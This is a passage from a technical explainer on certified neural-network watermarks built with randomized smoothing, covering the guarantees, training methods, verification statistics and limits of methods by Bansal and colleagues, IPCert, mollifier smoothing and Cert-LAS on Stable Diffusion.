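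The owner can calculate this bound before releasing the model, but has to estimate the percentile from a sample of noisy copies. Bansal and colleagues use 10,000. The 16th percentile is roughly the 1,587th-lowest accuracy in that sample, but by chance this value could be higher than the true percentile. An owner who wanted 99.9 per cent confidence would use about the 1,474th-lowest instead. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies scored perfectly, a guarantee at this confidence level would extend only to about 3.2σ.

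The watermark has to survive random noise thousands of times longer than the worst-case change it is certified against. ResNet-18, the classifier in these experiments, has about 11 million weights by the usual count. Noise with σ = 1 has a length of about the square root of that number, or 3,300, while the certified distance is around 1. This ratio is the factor √d from the comparison of random and worst-case directions.

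### Training on noisy copies

An ordinary watermark would not survive so much noise, so Bansal and colleagues train theirs on noisy copies of the model. Each epoch runs as follows:

1. Update the weights on the ordinary training images in the usual way.
2. Take a batch of trigger images and add noise to the weights, raising its standard deviation from near 0 to 1 in 20 equal steps.
3. At each step, draw 100 noise vectors and compute the gradient of the trigger loss for each noisy copy.
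4. Average the gradients and use the result to update the weights without noise.

The noise rises gradually because adding a large amount at once made training unstable. Training also leaves out the watermark for the first five epochs, which recovers some accuracy on ordinary images. The method makes the watermark tolerate typical noise, without searching for weight changes that damage it as min-max training does. The proof then derives a worst-case guarantee from that tolerance.

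The table shows certified trigger accuracy (per cent), the lowest median that any change within the given L2 distance can cause. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Data and trigger | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, text on the image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, noise on the image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated pictures | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 35 | 0 |
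| MNIST, text on the image | 100 | 95 | 47 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, noise on the image | 100 | 91 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, unrelated pictures | 100 | 94 | 45 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A zero in the table means that the proof guarantees nothing at that distance, not that anyone has found a change that removes the watermark.

Embedding the watermark lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 89.3 to 86.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, and by about one percentage point or less on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Raising the noise level σ from 1 to 1.2 increased the certified trigger accuracy at a distance of 1 from 51 to 98 per cent, but lowered ordinary accuracy further, to 84.2 per cent. With σ = 1.5, the same training settings no longer worked.

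The smoothed and plain tests can each detect a watermark that the other misses. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the plain trigger accuracy was about 10 per cent, which is chance level, but the smoothed accuracy was still 100 per cent. In another test, retraining only the last layer brought the smoothed accuracy to 0 in about half a minute while the plain accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, probably because the new layer had not been trained to handle noise. A verifier with access to the weights should therefore run both tests, with thresholds that keep the combined false-positive rate within the limit.

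### Voting on each trigger image

*IPCert* (Jiang, Fang and Gong, 2023) replaced the median with a separate vote on each trigger image. Every noisy copy predicts a label for the image, and the most common label wins. The score is the share of trigger images whose winning label matches the agreed one.

If the winning label has a probability of at least p_A among noisy copies, and no other label has a probability above p_B, the vote on that image can't change within the distance

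r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For example, r is about 1.46σ when p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05. The certified score at distance R is the share of trigger images for which the agreed label wins and the radius is above R.

Voting helps when different copies fail on different images. Suppose each of ten trigger images gets the agreed label in 80 per cent of noisy copies, independently of the others. The median accuracy is 80 per cent, but the agreed label wins all ten votes, and none of those results can change within a distance of 0.84σ. At that distance, the median method would guarantee only 70 per cent. Voting can also do worse than the median method, because its score would be zero if a wrong label won narrowly on every image, even if many noisy copies gave the agreed labels.

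On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, Jiang and colleagues certified all the trigger labels up to a distance of 1.25. In their experiments with median smoothing, a large share of the labels could fail beyond 0.75. Across 50 independently trained models, the highest score was 15 per cent with voting and 16 per cent with the median, so neither method would have falsely flagged any of them at a threshold of, for example, 30 per cent. A sample of 50 is only large enough to establish that the false-positive rate is below about 6 per cent.

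The bounds for each trigger image hold with 99.9 per cent confidence, so the chance of at least one error among 100 images could be as high as 10 per cent. An owner who wants 99.9 per cent confidence in all 100 together can require 99.999 per cent for each image, which shortens the radii slightly.

More noise doesn't always improve certified scores, because it also makes the votes less decisive. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, watermarks got their best certified scores at σ = 0.5. Jiang and colleagues had to lower σ to 0.01 for fingerprints, which rely on a model's existing behaviour and so can't be trained to tolerate noise. The certified distances for fingerprints are therefore far shorter.

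### Changes measured per weight

Gaussian smoothing suits the L2 norm but gives weak guarantees when the limit applies to each weight separately. If each of ResNet-18's 11 million weights can change by up to s, the L2 norm of the total change can reach about 3,300 · s. A certified L2 distance of 1 then covers per-weight changes of only about 0.0003, and this limit shrinks as networks grow.

In *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) address this problem with a different kind of averaging, based on a mollifier, a smooth weighting function that evens out a rough function over a neighbourhood of each point. They derive a certified radius that doesn't depend on the number of weights, for every Lp norm from p = 1 (the sum of the absolute changes) to p = ∞ (the largest change to any weight).

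They also replace most of the sampling with an approximation based on partial differential equations, which can describe averaging. For instance, averaging a function over Gaussian noise gives the same result as treating the function as a starting temperature and letting the heat spread for a fixed time, so one can solve the heat equation instead of drawing thousands of noise vectors. According to Ren and colleagues, the guarantee still holds with their approximation.

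### How far real changes move a classifier

A certified distance of about 1 can be compared with the distance at which an attack defeats an unprotected watermark. Jiang and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps to search for worst-case weight changes to watermarked classifiers without certified protection, while keeping accuracy on normal images high. On CIFAR-10, the share of trigger images that received their assigned labels fell almost to zero at an L2 distance of 2. A guarantee up to 1.25 covers more than half that distance.

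Fine-tuning can move the weights well beyond a radius of 1. Bansal and colleagues found that the first epoch on CIFAR-10 moved them by 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by 19.9 at 0.001. They estimate that at the lower rate, the weights leave that radius after a third to a half of an epoch.

They argue nonetheless that a guarantee beyond 1.8 would be meaningless, because when they searched for changes that damage ordinary accuracy, it fell to 67 per cent at a distance of 1 and to 8 per cent at 1.8. This shows only that some models at that distance are useless. A copy that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 epochs lay 15.8 from the original and still classified 92 per cent of normal images correctly. An owner would have good reason to want a guarantee that covered such a model, but these certificates stop at less than a tenth of that distance.

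### Cert-LAS and noise by layer

Cert-LAS applies smoothing to Stable Diffusion v1.4. Qi and colleagues give each layer of the UNet its own noise level, based on how much fine-tuning tends to move it. They first fine-tune the unmarked model briefly and measure the root-mean-square change per weight in every layer. Dividing a layer's value by the average over all layers gives its fine-tuning sensitivity, LFS(l). The noise level of layer l is then

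σ_l = σ_u · LFS(l) · √( Σ d_j / Σ d_j · LFS(j)² ),

where d_j is the number of weights in layer j, the sums run over all layers, and σ_u is the overall noise level, 0.01 by default. The square root keeps the total amount of noise the same as if every weight had noise of 0.01.

For example, suppose a network has a layer of 900 weights with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a layer of 100 weights with a sensitivity of 1.5. Their noise levels are 0.0075 and 0.022, respectively. The guarantee is expressed in multiples of these levels, so a radius of 1 covers a change of up to 0.022 in the small layer but only 0.0075 in the large one. With uniform noise, it would cover a change of up to 0.01 in either layer. The method therefore covers larger changes in the layers that fine-tuning moves most and smaller changes in the others, which an attacker could target.

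The owner adds this noise to the weights while embedding the watermark. Averaging over many noise vectors at every step would be slow, and noisy copies of a pre-trained generator produce almost the same gradients early in training. Qi and colleagues therefore start with one noise vector per step and double the number at regular intervals up to a maximum. This cut the training time from 9.4 to 2.2 hours on four A100 processors.

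### The two statistics and the threshold

To verify a suspect model, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Draw M noise vectors and add each of them to both the suspect generator and an unwatermarked reference.
2. Generate N images from the prompt "a photo of a cat" with every noisy copy.
3. Label the images with the private classifier.
4. Calculate watermark robustness (WR), the share of the suspect's images that get the target label ("dog", in this case), and reference probability (RP), the same share for the reference.

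The verifier claims ownership if WR is significantly higher than RP in a paired t-test. Given an upper bound ζ on RP, Qi and colleagues turn this test into a fixed threshold. The claim succeeds when

WR − ζ > t · √( [WR(1 − WR) + ζ(1 − ζ)] / (M · N) ),

where t is the critical value for the chosen significance level. The square root estimates how much the difference would vary by chance over M · N pairs of labels. With 100 noise vectors, 100 images, ζ = 0.2 and a significance level of 5 per cent, t is about 1.66 and the threshold is a WR of about 0.209.

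That is only slightly above the bound on the reference, so the choice of ζ matters a great deal. Qi and colleagues measured a WR of 0.312 when they tested an unmarked SDXL model as the suspect, so a threshold of 0.209 would have led to a false accusation. Their default threshold of 0.426 did not, although the measured RP in that set-up was only 0.125. With 10,000 pairs of labels, the formula gives 0.426 only if ζ is about 0.41. An owner should choose ζ to cover the range of innocent models that might be suspected, instead of relying on a single reference.

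### From the statistics to a radius

Before release, the owner estimates how often noisy copies of the watermarked model reach various levels of WR. If a share P of the copies reaches level s, a weight shift of scaled length r can lower that share to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − r). Scaled length is the L2 norm of the shift after each layer's part is divided by that layer's noise level.

Suppose 95 per cent of noisy copies give the target label to at least 80 per cent of their images. After a shift of scaled length 1, at least Φ(1.645 − 1), or 74 per cent, of the copies still do so, and the expected WR is therefore at least 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.59. The bound falls to a threshold of 0.426 at a length of about 1.56, which would be the certified radius. Lowering the threshold to 0.209 would extend the radius to 2.28 but protect innocent models less strictly.

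Qi and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by adding up the contributions of 100 such levels. To allow for sampling error, they use a lower confidence limit for the shares P and an upper one for RP.

The proof shows only that the expected WR stays above the threshold, but the verifier measures WR on a finite sample. If the expected value is just above the threshold, the measured value will fall below it about half the time. A reliable claim near the edge of the radius therefore needs extra margin or a larger sample.

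The table compares noise by layer with uniform noise at three overall strengths. All radii use the noise at strength 1.0 as their unit.

| Noise strength | Success rate, uniform | Success rate, by layer | Radius, uniform | Radius, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.812 | 1.000 | 0.81 | 1.48 |
| 1.2 | 0.647 | 0.938 | 0.45 | 1.68 |
| 1.4 | 0.385 | 0.847 | 0.00 | 1.43 |

The watermark with uniform noise got weaker as the noise grew, and the pictures became more like the original model's. Qi and colleagues conclude that the generator failed to learn the watermark under uniform noise.

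Noise set by layer has the larger radius, but it can protect some layers against a smaller change than uniform noise does. At strength 1.0, the uniform radius of 0.81 covers an L2 change of 0.0081 in any layer. The radius of 1.48 for noise set by layer covers less than that in any layer with a noise level below about 0.0055. The uniform radius was also calculated with an earlier formula, which may account for part of the difference between the two radii.

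### Certified distance and tested distance

With uniform noise of 0.01 per weight, a radius of 1.48 corresponds to an L2 distance of 1.48 × 0.01, or about 0.015. Varying the noise by layer can't increase this distance for changes that may fall anywhere in the network, because the layer with the least noise sets the limit, and its noise can't exceed the overall level of 0.01.

Qi and colleagues tested much larger changes. Without smoothing, as described earlier, Cert-LAS failed completely under a worst-case search at every budget. With smoothing, its true-positive rate (TPR) at a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁶ stayed high:

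| L2 budget | Multiple of 0.0148 | TPR with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 1.000 |
| 0.4 | 27 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 41 | 0.984 |
| 0.8 | 54 | 0.965 |

These good results are empirical, because every budget in the table is well outside the guarantee. Even a harmless modification can exceed the certified distance. By the earlier estimate, converting the UNet from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changes the weights by an L2 distance of about 0.06, four times the certified distance.

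Qi and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight. For any change beyond the limit, some scoring function is consistent with the owner's measurements and still fails verification. That function is a worst case, and a real generator may behave much better. Still, nobody can enlarge the guaranteed radius from the same measurements without adding assumptions about the model.

How far the test results can be trusted depends on how well the search finds damaging weight changes. Qi and colleagues do not mention adding noise to the weights during the search, although the verifier adds noise afterwards. A search aimed at the smoothed test would average its gradients over noisy copies of the weights, and it might find changes that do more damage at the same distance. An owner who wants to rely on smoothing beyond the certified radius should run that search.

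### Two success rates for the same model

At an L2 budget of 0.8, the true-positive rate (TPR) was 0.965, but the verification success rate was about 0.67. The TPR was higher despite its stricter false-positive rate because the two measures use different information.

The TPR comes from the sign test, which checks only whether the suspect's score is lower than the reference's. The success rate depends on whether the classifier chooses the target label. Suppose the score for "cat" is 0.51 for the suspect's picture and 0.53 for the reference's. The classifier labels both pictures "cat", so the watermark doesn't change the label, but the sign test still counts a difference in the expected direction. A weight change can therefore undo many of the wrong labels while leaving a consistent shift in the scores.

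Qi and colleagues define the success rate as the share of verification attempts that confirm ownership, but their numbers fit this definition poorly. On the modified model, they measured rates of 0.676, 0.671 and 0.670 with 10, 100 and 1,000 noise vectors. If each attempt were a complete test against a fixed threshold, the rate should move towards 0 or 1 as the sample grows. The stable rate looks more like the average share of images with the target label, which is WR. If so, the modified model's WR would still be above the default threshold of 0.426, and the verifier would still claim ownership.

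The guarantee covers only the label-based test. No theorem covers the sign test, so its true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁶ are not certified at any distance.

### The significance level behind the guarantee

The certified radius applies to the t-test at a significance level of 0.05, not 10⁻⁶. At that level, the test would flag one innocent model in 20, even if each behaved exactly like the reference and all the assumptions held.

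In theory, a stricter significance level raises the threshold only slightly. In the example with 100 noise vectors, 100 images and ζ = 0.2, a level of 10⁻⁶ raises it from 0.209 to about 0.229. The owner would also need stricter confidence limits for P and RP, which would shorten the radius further.

The small increase depends on treating all 10,000 pairs of labels as independent, but each noise vector changes the whole generator and so affects all 100 images made with it. If one noisy copy tends to produce ambiguous cats, many of its images will get the same wrong label. Starting images also differ, and some may get the target label under almost any noise. Both effects make WR vary more than the formula allows.

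In the extreme case, where all the images from a noisy copy got the same label, the sample would contain only 100 independent results for each generator. The threshold would then have to be about 0.30 at a significance level of 0.05 and about 0.52 at 10⁻⁶. The correct threshold probably lies between these values and those from the published formula. A verifier can avoid part of the problem by averaging the difference between suspect and reference over each noise vector's images and applying the t-test to those 100 averages, but more images per noise vector would not make up for too few noise vectors.

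Sampling also takes time. Verification with 100 noise vectors and 100 images took 2.2 hours, and increasing the noise vectors to 1,000 raised the time to 22 hours.

### When the verifier has no access to the weights

The guarantees of Bansal and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Cert-LAS do not hold when the suspect model is available only as a service, because the verifier can't add noise to its weights. A verifier could ask the operator to run the noisy copies, but an operator who has stolen the model has an incentive to return false results.

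The owner can still run the plain Cert-LAS test on the outputs, but would need the weights, for instance through a court order, to regain the protection that smoothing provides.
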